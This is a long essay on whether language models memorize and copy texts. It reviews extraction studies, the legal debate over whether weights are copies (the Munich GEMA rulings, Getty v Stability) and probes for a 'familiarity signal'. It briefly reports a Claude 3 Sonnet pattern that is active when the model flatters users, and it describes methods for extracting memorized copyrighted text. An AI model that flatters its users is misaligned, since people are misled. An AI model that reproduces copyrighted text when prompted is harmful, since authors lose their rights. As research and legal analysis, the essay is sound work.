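All three models had both books in their training data, so a plaintiff could prove access equally well in every case, but the chance that a particular output came from the book varies. An average across many books doesn't show this variation either. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but almost all of *1984*.

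The researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and generated the rest with beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and selects the most probable. They supplied a heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. The output was a nearly exact copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

To check that the method does not find copying where there was none, the researchers ran it on books published in 2025, after Llama's training cutoff. In one of these, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the only passages that passed the test were the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Even with prompts of up to 800 tokens, the model had only about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of generating the most likely of the other passages. Longer prompts did extract more text from books the model had seen, raising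 the extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

This is very good evidence of what the models have memorized, but ordinary users don't type in half a novel to get the other half. The models were also plain text-completion models, not chatbots.

### Ordinary requests

The study by Aerni and colleagues is closer to the parent's situation. People also repeat phrases already on the web, so the study's main figures, such as the 2.5% of outputs with a matching string of 100 characters, do not by themselves show copying. To compare chatbots with people, the researchers collected short stories, film reviews and explanations that people had posted online after the models' cutoff dates, and gave the chatbots the same tasks.

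For all three tasks, the median human text contained no fifty-character string that matched text on the web. For the chatbots, the median share of matching text was as high as 7.5%. The human average for film reviews was above 7%, but copied reviews appear to have raised it. The researchers checked 135 human reviews that overlapped the web almost entirely and found that 122 were copies of older reviews.

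They also had chatbots write news articles about real events from before and after the cutoff. The articles about earlier events contained nearly twice as much matching text. Both sets used common journalistic phrases, so the difference probably comes from memorized reports. The comparison is rough because the two sets covered different events.

The longest matches were almost certainly copied. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial about setting up a web server. Telling the models not to reproduce existing text lowered the average overlap, from about 16% to 6% for the Llama models, but matches of 600 to 700 characters still appeared. Newer models may behave differently.

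### Matches that prove little

A count of the fifty-character matches that Aerni and colleagues found does not distinguish stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", from half-sentences that appear on only a handful of web pages.

Cooper and colleagues measured how much prediction can inflate estimates of memorization. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had seen in training and 5,000 from entries dated after its cutoff. It continued the seen passages correctly for ten tokens 7.54% of the time and the newer ones 1.84% of the time, so prediction alone could account for almost a quarter of the apparent memorization. Over fifty tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among the newer passages was text the model had probably seen after all.

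The prompt can also supply the matching words. Cooper's 2026 essay is mainly an attack on *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books. Its researchers summarized each excerpt of a book in detail, asked a specially trained model to expand the summary in the author's style, and repeated this 100 times. They counted every run of five matching words. Cooper invents a summary in which a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam decide to go down to the marsh. A model that writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" could match eight words in a row without having been trained on the book.

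The paper's own results give reason for caution. In 24 of its 243 combinations of book and model, it reported that the model had memorized between 20% and 51% of the book, although no output matched the excerpt it was based on for more than 20 words. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of several hundred words, are genuine. The essay objects that the headline figure mixes them with fragments that may mean nothing, and that people preparing lawsuits want to cite that figure.

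A long prompt can still show that a model has memorized a text, as long as the same kind of prompt fails with text the model has never seen. The 800-token extracts from *Beloved* brought out memorized text, while equally long extracts from an unseen novel did not. Some researchers search automatically for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. This works for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing the shots you don't take, but Cooper and colleagues got the same result with a remark a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's cutoff.

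*Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate memory from guesswork by removing words that are hard to guess from context and asking the model to restore them. In one example, a speaker tells somebody, "you're basically a hexagon". A model that fills in "hexagon" has probably seen the sentence before. When GPT-4 restored at least two such words in a passage of fiction, the passage came from the set of supposedly familiar books about 82% of the time. The ordinary method, which compares the model's continuation with the original, gave about 57%, and guessing would give 50%. The familiar set consisted of popular books and the unfamiliar set of new ones, so part of the difference might come from how much other people had written about the popular books.

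An expert examining the lullaby should focus on the songwriter's least predictable words. An odd image or ungrammatical line that also appears in the chatbot's version is strong evidence of copying, while a shared rhyme of "night" with "light" is weak evidence. Courts have long reasoned the same way about human copyists who reproduce an earlier work's mistakes.

Even when a match proves that a model copied, the model may have copied from a different source. Cooper and colleagues tested whether Phi 4, a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, could complete passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could do so in four places, all of them famous quotations, including one from the King James Bible and one from a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had evidently memorized the quotations, but nothing suggests that it took them from Coates. The chatbot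 could likewise have copied an old nursery rhyme that the songwriter also used.

### Text that comes back after removal

One experiment appears to undermine the inference that matching text was copied. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected fifty-token sequences that a model could complete exactly when given the first half, including 175,813 for the largest model. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them.

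When Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for a random sample of the surviving sequences, they found near-duplicates of all of them. Copies with one different word or a different layout had escaped the filter, so this result doesn't prove that models write existing text independently, as a defendant might claim. Liu and colleagues then used a much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target. Only about 1% of the sequences survived, and these were increasingly patterns that a model can continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had creatively reinvented a text.

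The result undermines the narrower claim that a model which completes a passage must have had that exact string in its training data. Copyright law does not require access to the exact string. A songwriter who learns a tune from a slightly inaccurate cover version and reuses it has still copied the original. Similarly, if a company deletes a song's official lyrics page from the training data but leaves thirty fan transcriptions, a model that reproduces the lyrics has not created them independently.

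The experiment also has limits in the other direction. The models were small by current standards, and a completion of 25 tokens is only half the length that researchers usually require. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-deletion test on a model with about a billion parameters and found that many of the memorized sequences were software licenses and other boilerplate rather than creative writing.

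Near-duplicates also complicate measurement. The lullaby differs from the song in two or three places, so a test that requires the whole verse to match exactly would miss it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) addresses such inexact matches and uses text from outside the training data as a control, to check that the looser standard does not create false matches. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues found that allowing changes to up to five tokens in fifty raised the extractable share from 12.3% to at least 18.7%.

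### Copies of copies

A model can learn a text without its developer ever obtaining the original. The seven largest models in the book study by Cooper and colleagues had all memorized the same famous passages of *Beloved*, which many websites quote. Some of these models may not have had the whole novel in their training data, but the quotations were enough to give them access to those passages.

A developer might show that it never downloaded the songwriter's album or an official lyrics page, but that wouldn't rule out copying. The chatbot could have picked up the verse from a parenting blog, a review or a forum where somebody asked for the words, and that would still be copying. But a website may quote only the chorus, in which case a match with the chorus doesn't show whether the model was trained on the rest of the song.

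The intermediate source can also be another model, since companies increasingly train new models on text generated by older ones. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a first model trained on copyrighted works. Its developer filters the outputs to remove obvious copying and uses them to train a second model, which helps to train a third. They argue that after a few rounds any overlap with the original works will look like coincidence, and that an author has no realistic way to trace the chain.

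One proposed solution borrows from the criminal procedure rule that courts exclude evidence obtained through an illegal search, along with whatever that evidence led to. If a court has found that the first model's training infringed, it would presume that models derived mainly from that model's outputs are also tainted. The developer of a later model could rebut the presumption by showing that its training data came from independent, lawful sources.

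Moving the burden makes sense because the developer, not the songwriter, has the records. The claim that copying becomes undetectable is harder to accept. Sixty matching words are no more likely to be a coincidence in a third-generation model than in a first-generation one, so the songwriter could prove copying in fact from the match even if nobody knew how the words reached the model. Mukherjee and Chang would also apply their presumption where nobody can show any similarity between an output and the original, but it's doubtful that the later model has then copied anything copyright protects.

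They are right to distrust filtering, though. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts that their models were very unlikely to have seen and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In some versions, they replaced every second token with a random one, so no two consecutive tokens of the original remained. After brief training on these, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce one of the texts word for word. Liu and colleagues damaged the texts deliberately, and ordinary model outputs would rarely cover a single song so completely. But the experiment shows that a developer can remove every recognizable line of a text from the training data and still get a model that reproduces it.

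## Does the model hold a copy before anyone prompts it?

If the lullaby's verse came from the song, the developer's training program had changed the model's weights long before the parent typed anything. The copying took place in training if those weights count as a copy of the song, and the state of mind to examine is then that of the people who chose the training data and ran the program. If the only copy is the one on the parent's screen, a court would look instead at whoever or whatever produced the output, and the user's volition becomes an issue.

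If the weights are the copy, it makes little sense to ask what the model knew when that copy was made, because the model is more like the paper in a printing press than the printer. Familiarity and aim would matter only for the verse on the screen, which would be a second copy.

The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed stably enough to be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated" for more than a moment, with a machine's help if necessary. According to Mark Lemley and A. Feder Cooper in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, no US court has decided whether a model's weights can meet this definition. Courts have rejected only the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data.

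The statute gives courts little guidance. Read literally, it counts a work as fixed only if the author, or someone with the author's permission, fixed it. On that reading, an unauthorized copy would not count as a copy. Courts have ignored this problem or never noticed it.

### Toothpicks, locked files and brain scans

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work is legally a copy of it. They were answering, among others, the economist Tyler Cowen, who had mocked the *New York Times* for suing OpenAI. Cowen wrote that if you measure a toothpick exactly enough, convert the length to binary and translate it into English, you can find any *Times* article in it. You only need to know where to look, which he called the prompt.

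A little arithmetic shows what is wrong with the joke. If a model gives a text the probability P after some prompt, then singling out that text takes a further

log₂(1/P) bits

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Take the lullaby's verse of about eighty tokens, and suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens:

| Probability of each correct token | Bits still needed to single out the verse |
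|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (every token equally likely) | about 1,330 |
| 0.3 (a good guess at unfamiliar prose) | about 139 |
| 0.9 | about 12 |
| 0.99 | about 1 |

The person measuring the toothpick has to supply all 1,330 bits, so the article comes from that person. General knowledge of English reduces the number of bits needed to about 139. If the model needs only one more bit, the other 138 or so came from the prompt or from what the model learned about this particular verse, and the parent's prompt contained none of the verse's words. Lemley and Cooper make a similar point about Microsoft Word, which contains every letter needed for *Harry Potter* but can't produce the novel unless someone types it in.

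Haviv and colleagues accept that weights contain information about the training data. They deny that this makes the weights a copy, because in their view courts have cared less about whether information is present than about whether people can retrieve it. They offer three comparisons:

- An encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key contains as much information as the readable version, but is arguably not a copy.
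- An expert may be able to reconstruct a deleted file from a hard drive with prior knowledge, invasive techniques and a lot of effort. That differs from a drive that simply stores the file.
- Researchers can partly reconstruct a picture from scans of the brain of someone looking at it. They use software trained on other pictures, which fills in what the scan leaves out. Their success does not show that there is a copy of the picture in the brain.

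Haviv and colleagues argue that extraction experiments resemble the last two cases, because the researchers type in passages of a book to get other passages out. They allow that a model can contain a copy. For instance, a nearest-neighbor program answers by finding the most similar example in its data, and its parameters are the data itself. They would like theorists to define a test that resembles a PDF reader, which opens any file without needing information about its contents. The parent, however, used the chatbot in much the same way, typing an ordinary request without knowing the song.

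The brain-scan comparison is also imperfect because, as Lemley and Cooper reply, a scanner records only an indirect trace that a separate system turns into a picture, whereas a language model generates the text itself. A prompt affects only whether text memorized in training becomes visible. A language model may also fill gaps using its general knowledge of English, but the tests on books published after training show that such guesswork achieves little over fifty tokens.

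### How easily must the work come out?

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to take a functional approach, in which a model contains a copy of a work if and only if somebody can extract the work with relatively little effort. Cooper also co-wrote the earlier essay with Grimmelmann. Both essays say that memorized text is in the weights, but Lemley and Cooper doubt that the law will call it a copy in every case.

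The answer depends on the work. Llama 3.1 70B reliably reproduces the first *Harry Potter* book, so Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find a copy of it in the model, or at least a near-perfect blueprint for making one. The same model reproduces almost none of *Sandman Slim*, so on present evidence it contains no copy of that book.

It is harder to say whether a model holds a copy of a work that it outputs only once in hundreds or thousands of tries. Lemley and Cooper picture the model as a huge decision tree that branches at every token. If the one output in a thousand that matches a book is already stored in the model, then the other 999 seem to be stored there too, along with more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. It seems more natural to say that the system produces each text when somebody asks. Lemley and Cooper compare the model to the video game *No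 Man's Sky*, which generates planets as players arrive. A court would probably not say that a planet nobody has visited is already fixed in the game.

But Lemley and Cooper also answer this argument. The memorized text may have a probability of 1 in 1,000 while each alternative has 1 in 100 million, so running the prompt another thousand times will probably produce the memorized text again but not any given alternative. The memorized text is therefore very different from an unvisited planet. They still conclude, tentatively, that such a model holds a set of ingredients and not the finished product.

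The number of tries is also an unreliable measure of effort, because it depends on the method. A text with a probability of 1 in 1,000 can still be by far the most likely continuation, and a search for the most likely continuation will then find it on the first run. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge this and expect better methods to reveal more memorized text. Researchers have also recovered long, nearly verbatim passages of books from commercial chatbots.

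Under this test, the same weights could go from not being a copy one year to being one the next because somebody published a better way to search them. That complicates matters if a court wants to know what the developer knew during training. The developer could have known that its model would memorize some texts, but perhaps not that anyone could extract this song.

If a model's weights contain a copy, that copy would infringe even if no user ever saw a word of it, unless an exception such as fair use applied. Everyone who downloaded an openly released model would make another copy, while a company that keeps its model on its own servers would make far fewer. A court could also order the developer to destroy the model, as the *Times* has requested in its suit. Lemley and Cooper think a court might excuse a copy that nobody can practically reach as too trivial to count, though no court has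 yet excused one on that ground.

Lemley and Cooper dislike their own conclusion and would prefer a law that covered only infringing outputs. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these suits, but as of July 2026 he had no clients. Haviv and colleagues want much the same rule and believe US law already contains it. Lemley and Cooper have the better argument about current law, since courts have repeatedly found infringement in copies that no audience ever saw.

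### Munich: nine songs in the weights

The Munich regional court decided this question in favor of songwriters in LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). GEMA had sued two OpenAI companies over nine well-known German lyrics, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Rolf Zuckowski's Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". With web search switched off, GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the words of each song by title and received altered versions. In some tests, they had set up the chatbot as an expert that knew all lyrics.

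Nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data, but OpenAI argued that its models contained no copy, because no identifiable set of data in them embodied the songs. With every earlier technology, it said, one could point to the file, even a fragmented one, whereas in a language model the probability of a particular sequence of words emerges only when the system processes a prompt. OpenAI also said that nearly all the outputs were hallucinations, text the model had made up rather than regurgitated.

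GEMA replied that a trained model is a fixed mathematical function, and that the variation comes from a sampling step OpenAI chose to add afterwards. This is a good answer to the claim that chance alone prevents weights from being a copy, but it leaves open how high the probabilities must be for the weights to count as one.

The court compared the lyrics with the outputs and found that the models had memorized them. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The court required only that the parameters were in the model and that a user could make the work perceptible through them. GEMA did not have to show where each song was in the weights. According to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025), it did not matter that the lyrics were fixed only as probability values.

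European law lets people copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. LG München I held that this exception covers copies made while assembling training data but not copies that end up in the model, because those do more than prepare for the analysis. PwC Deutschland reports that the court considered the risk of memorization to come solely from OpenAI's side.

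The judgment treats the copy in the model and the copy in the output as separate infringements. For the output, the court asked who controlled the act. It found that OpenAI did, because the prompts were simple, but that a user who provokes an output can take over that control. For the copy in the model, the court had no user to consider.

OpenAI had also argued that it was not at fault. German law awards damages only for intentional or negligent infringement, and the court declared OpenAI liable for damages for both kinds of copy. It must therefore have found the company at least negligent in how it made or used its models, as well as in how it answered prompts. The court did not need to decide what the models knew to reach either finding.

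OpenAI's appeal is pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. The first court saw no need to consult the European Court of Justice but, according to IRIS Merlin, pointed to a Hungarian case already pending there, *Like Company v Google*. Digital Policy Alert reports that an Advocate General, who advises the European court, has since concluded that chatbots may infringe press publishers' rights when they reuse articles in real time. Real-time reuse resembles retrieval more than memorization, so this conclusion may not help much in deciding whether a model's weights contain a copy.

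The Munich court went further in GEMA's case against Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists four infringements: copying for training in the United States, memorization in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and the outputs. The court compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording. These formats discard detail to save space, and people still call the result a copy. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

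### London and Delhi

A week before the Munich ruling against OpenAI, the English High Court reached the opposite result about a different kind of model. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. It kept a claim under a rule against importing an "infringing copy", since people in Britain could download the model. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such a copy because making it had involved copying the photographs.

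The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible like a set of weights could be an infringing copy, but only if it stored or reproduced the works. In a passage that Lemley and Cooper quote, she wrote that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images, and that a single image has only a limited effect on them. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

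The results of the Suno ruling and this one may be compatible, although The Freelance says that the two directly contradict each other. The Munich court asked what a user could get out, while the London court asked what the weights stored. Lemley and Cooper stress that the courts also had different evidence before them, about a different medium. One photograph among billions may leave hardly any trace, while a famous lyric appears on many websites. Haviv and colleagues add that Getty could bring out its watermark only by imitating the exact wording of its own captions, whereas GEMA's lawyers needed little more than a song's title. An English court would have a much harder case if the evidence were a memorized lyric.

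The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024. At the outset, the court asked separately whether OpenAI infringes by storing ANI's reports to train ChatGPT and whether it infringes by using them to answer people. Answering the first question would not necessarily settle whether the model's weights contain a copy, because a company can store an article that its model never memorizes.

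### Why a memory is not a copy

Memorizing a song does not infringe its copyright. Kern could have hummed "Dardanella" to himself for years, and Fisher would have had no claim until Kern used the tune in "Kalua". Nobody reads the Act as making Kern's brain a copy, although the statutory definition might seem to cover it, since his brain is a material object that stored the tune stably enough for him to reproduce it. There are several possible reasons for excluding it.

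One is freedom of thought. People cannot help remembering what they hear, and a court could hardly order them to forget it. In a footnote, Lemley and Cooper cite the scholar Tyler Ochoa's warning that if derivative works did not have to be fixed, it would be illegal merely to imagine a changed version of a protected work. A set of weights has no private thoughts to protect, and its owner can delete it. This difference may also explain why the brain-scan comparison seems persuasive. We are sure that the viewer's brain contains no infringing copy, but our certainty may come from what we owe to people rather than from how brains store pictures.

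Memories are also hard to share. A producer who wants the singer's five hundred songs has to ask her to perform them one at a time, and she can't hand her memory to another singer. Weights are files, so a company can copy them in full to a thousand servers, sell them or publish them, and every recipient gets whatever the model has memorized. This is close to the harm copyright was designed to prevent, so the exemption fits an openly released model badly. It fits somewhat better if the developer sells only answers, as an agency might hire out the singer, although even that developer will usually run many copies of the weights.

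The argument from learning is stronger. People need to remember examples to learn a language or an art, and some theoretical work reviewed by Haviv and colleagues suggests that certain learning tasks cannot be solved without memorizing part of the data. OpenAI told the Munich court that analyzing texts in training is comparable to enjoying a work, which copyright does not restrict. But even if a model must memorize some of its data, it doesn't follow that it must memorize sixty consecutive words of a particular song. Where memorization is unavoidable, that seems a better reason to excuse a copy, for instance as fair use, than to deny that it exists.

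A listener like Kern can plead that he did not choose which tunes stayed in his head, but a developer cannot make the same plea about its model. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that how much a model memorizes depends on choices about what to train it on and how to run the training. A developer can remove repeated lyrics from its data before training and test the model before releasing it.

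## Does the model register that it is reciting?

Even a careful developer will probably release a model that can recite some songs. The model's internal state may be different when it recites a song than when it writes a new verse. Any such difference is a familiarity signal, which is the closest thing researchers can look for in a model to a person's sense of having heard something before. Kern said he had no such sense about his bass line.

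Researchers look for signs that the model registers its reciting in the activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes each token. Activations change with every token, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next.

### What would count

A claim that the chatbot "knew" it was reciting could rest on any of four findings:

| Finding | What a researcher would have to show | In the lullaby case |
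|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A separate program can tell memorized text from other text by reading the activations | An engineer watching the activations could have seen that the verse was old |
| Used | Changing this information inside the model changes what the model does | The model's choice of words depended partly on the verse being old |
| Reportable | The model's answers about whether a text is memorized depend on this information | The chatbot, asked whether the verse was new, would have answered no because of its internal state |
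| Source named | The model can supply the work that the text came from | The chatbot could have named the song |

It is harder to show that a model uses information than to show that a program can decode it from the model, and hardest to show that the model can report it. Naming the source is only a partial exception. Titles and lyrics appear together online, so a model might supply the right title even if nothing inside it had marked the verse as existing text while it was writing.

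A model could also register that a text is familiar without registering that it is reciting it. A language model's activations at each position depend on the tokens so far, so they are the same whether the model generated those tokens or someone else supplied them. To register that it was reciting, the model would need to combine familiarity with information about who supplied the tokens, which it could get from the markers that separate the user's turns from its own.

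### Borrowing a standard from research on belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling something inside a language model a belief:

- **Accuracy.** What researchers read off is mostly true, at least on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** The reading stays the same when somebody rewords a sentence and reverses when somebody negates it.
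- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading works across different subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on the information when it determines its output.

All four requirements are matters of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote about the belief that a sentence is true, but the requirements also apply to the belief that a text is one the model has seen. A good familiarity signal would give the same result if the lullaby's line breaks changed, and it would work on code as well as on lyrics.

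High accuracy doesn't prove that a method detects truth. Earlier researchers had developed a method for reading truth from a model's activations, and it was right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The method had detected something that happened to accompany truth in the original sentences.

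Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' argument that a model can't know anything because all it does is predict the next word. They say this confuses what training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution rewards reproduction, yet people keep track of what is true because that helps them reproduce. Similarly, a familiarity signal could help a model predict text, because the next word of a known passage is much more certain than the next word of a new one. This is a reason to look for such a signal, but not evidence that one exists.

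*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives an example of how to test whether a network uses the information in its activations. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and found that they could read from its activations which squares held black tiles. This information could have been a side effect that didn't influence the network's moves, so they changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile to the pattern for a white one. The network then began making moves that suited the altered board.

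Chalmers also discusses a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters its user. He points out that one can flatter somebody without having the concept of flattery. Similarly, a pattern that is active whenever a model recites may just be part of reciting. An observer could use the pattern to detect recitation even if the model has no belief that it is reciting.

### Telling memorized text from other text

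Most studies of familiarity use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers give the model some texts it can recite and some it can't, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart. They often report how well the probe does this as an AUC (area under the curve).

If we pick one memorized text and one other text at random, the AUC is the chance that the probe gives the memorized one the higher score:

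AUC = P(score of a memorized text > score of another text)

Suppose the memorized texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and the others score 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of a memorized text and another text, only 0.6 and 0.7 are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.75. A probe that guessed at random would get 0.5. The share of the probe's alarms that are correct depends on the threshold and on how rare recitation is, so an AUC of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of them are correct.

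A simpler idea would be to use the model's confidence in each word, but a model is also confident of words that anyone could guess. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, separate memorized words from easy guesses by comparing the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the text:

ω = log P_model(next token) − log P_reference(next token)

If the training data contains somebody's phone number, both models may predict the word "is" after "phone number", so ω is near zero there. ω is high for the digits because only the first model has learned them. In a test on the Pythia models, this comparison identified the tokens that had gained most from being in the training data with an AUC of 0.95. The model's confidence alone had an AUC of 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

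The chatbot has no second model for comparison while it writes, so Zhang and colleagues use the comparison only in advance, to find directions in the activations that go with high values of ω. They then add a gate that alters the activations whenever the response along such a direction is strong enough. On Pythia-6.9B, the gate cut the share of test sequences that the model reproduced from 89.31% to 6.96%, but it also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. A system with such a gate would use the signal, but the original model might still not use it.

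### What else might a probe be detecting?

Some texts are easier to memorize than others. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) uses six features to forecast which texts a model will memorize before it has trained on them. One feature is how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. When near-exact matches were counted as memorized, the forecasts had an AUC of 0.960 for computer code and 0.931 for chatbot conversations. A probe could therefore score well by detecting which texts a model is likely to memorize, without detecting whether the model had seen them.

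In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2's activations show that it has seen a news story. They used BBC news from 2020 as familiar material and BBC news from 2024, after the model's release, as unfamiliar material. Their probe sorted the headlines into these two groups with about 80% accuracy.

But headlines from different years name different people and events. Ji and colleagues matched the 2020 and 2024 headlines for length and general meaning, which can't remove every clue to the date. A probe could learn which names and topics belong to 2024 and score well even if the model had been trained on none of the articles. Any test that compares text from before and after a model's release has this weakness unless the researchers show that the date alone can't explain the result. Ji and colleagues also had to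 assume that the 2020 articles were in the training data.

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) avoid the date problem by comparing memorized texts with rewritten versions. For example, the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, can recite the opening of a common software license, "Permission is hereby granted". The rewritten version begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". They train a probe on several such pairs and test it on a pair left out of training, so it can't succeed by learning the words of one license.

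A probe might still separate the pairs because rewritten text sounds odd. To allow for this, Rupa and Andy measure how well a probe can separate two rewritten versions from each other, and subtract:

gap = accuracy (memorized against rewritten) − accuracy (rewritten against rewritten again)

The average gap across the layers, the successive stages of a model's computation, was 0.347 for the small Pythia model, 0.191 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.297 for Mistral-7B. In a larger set of thirty texts confirmed to be in Pythia's training data, the gap peaked at 0.413.

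The study's most informative control is a Pythia model with random weights. It has never been trained, so it can't be familiar with any text, yet it showed an average gap of 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model on the same texts. More than half of the apparent signal could therefore come from the texts and the model's architecture. The rest is more convincing, partly because the trained model's gap appears in different layers. It peaked at 0.643 in the fourth of six layers, while the random model's gap was largest in the first layer and vanished by the last.

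The texts were mostly software licenses and web boilerplate, so it is unclear how well the probe would work on song lyrics. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the signal has passed a fair test of accuracy and a narrow test of uniformity.

### Does the signal do anything?

If the model used the signal to recite, removing it should stop the recitation. Rupa and Andy edited the activations at the fourth layer to remove the direction that their probe reads. The gap at that layer dropped from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model went on reciting. The log-probability of memorized text fell by only 0.053 to 0.116 per token, so each token became about 5% to 11% less probable on average. Rupa and Andy conclude that the signal is largely separate from the mechanism that produces recitation.

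The effect is small for one token but accumulates over a passage. Over eighty tokens, about the length of the lullaby's verse, a loss of that size makes the whole passage between 70 and 11,000 times less likely to appear in a random sample, compared with about seven times for ordinary text of the same length. So the direction seems to contribute something to recitation, even if the model can mostly do without it. Later layers partly rebuilt the signal, so it is hard to say what removing it completely would do.

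Reciting may not be a single state that a model could register. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) trained pairs of Pythia models from the same starting point on almost identical data, inserting new passages into the data of only one model in each pair. They then gave both models the same prompts, so neither the date nor the wording of a passage can explain a difference between them.

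The model that had never seen the passages still correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens that the other model had memorized. At that rate, a model could predict about twenty of the eighty tokens in the lullaby's verse without any memory of the song. Huang and colleagues also replaced activations from the opening of a memorized passage with activations from unrelated text, and many of the later words did not change. A closing bracket, for example, depended on the opening bracket and not on the prompt that had triggered the recitation.

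In another experiment, the researchers copied activations from the model that had memorized a passage into the one that hadn't. The second model could produce the next word or two of the passage, but almost never as many as four. The researchers found no single internal state that carried a whole passage, and concluded that recitation is in part ordinary text generation. A model may recall an unusual image in a song and then fill in the predictable words around it, much as it would in a new verse.

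Measurements by Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. In one set of math problems, runs of tokens on which the trained model beat the reference model averaged only 1.64 tokens. They caution that the length of these runs is not the length of memorized spans. Still, a familiarity signal might well come and go within a verse, and a probe that reads only one point could miss it.

Research since 2024 suggests that recitation is less thoroughly mixed with ordinary generation than Huang and colleagues thought. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, studied passages that Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters could complete exactly. They trained a classifier on the models' attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. The classifier could separate three groups:

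- passages the model can't complete;
- passages it can mostly guess from the opening, such as filled-in templates;
- passages it recalls.

The classifier's lowest F1 score across the three groups was 89%, where random guessing would give about 33%. A group's F1 score combines the share of its members that the classifier identifies with the share of the classifier's assignments to that group that are correct. The model relied more on its lower layers when guessing a passage, and more on links between neighboring words in the upper layers when recalling one. Some of what researchers count as memorization is therefore good guessing, but real recall leaves its own trace. Part of the classifier's success may come from the texts themselves, since a template full of repeated phrases produces a visible pattern in the attention weights.

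Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the parts of a model that start a recitation. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the small model GPT-Neo-125M could continue perfectly for fifty tokens, and shortened each prompt until removing one more token would make the model stop reciting it. For instance, after the words "is a Pakistani", the memorized article continues with "field hockey", but the model would write "politician" if it were not reciting.

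They swapped activations between such cases to look for a circuit, the smallest set of connections that accounts for the difference. They found a circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, that affects whether a recitation starts. Disrupting it also stopped recitations already under way, cutting the model's accuracy on the next memorized word from 97% to 12%. A circuit of 14 connections could keep a recitation going but was poor at starting one.

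These circuits look like a switch for recitation, and similar interventions also worked on computer code and general web text. Turning recitation off was much easier than turning it on. On web text, activating the small circuit raised accuracy on memorized words only from 5.2% to 23.8%. Lasy and colleagues found that the results largely failed to hold when they disabled connections in other ways, such as by setting activations to zero. They think such crude changes push a model too far from its normal state, but the circuits may also depend on how the team chose its examples.

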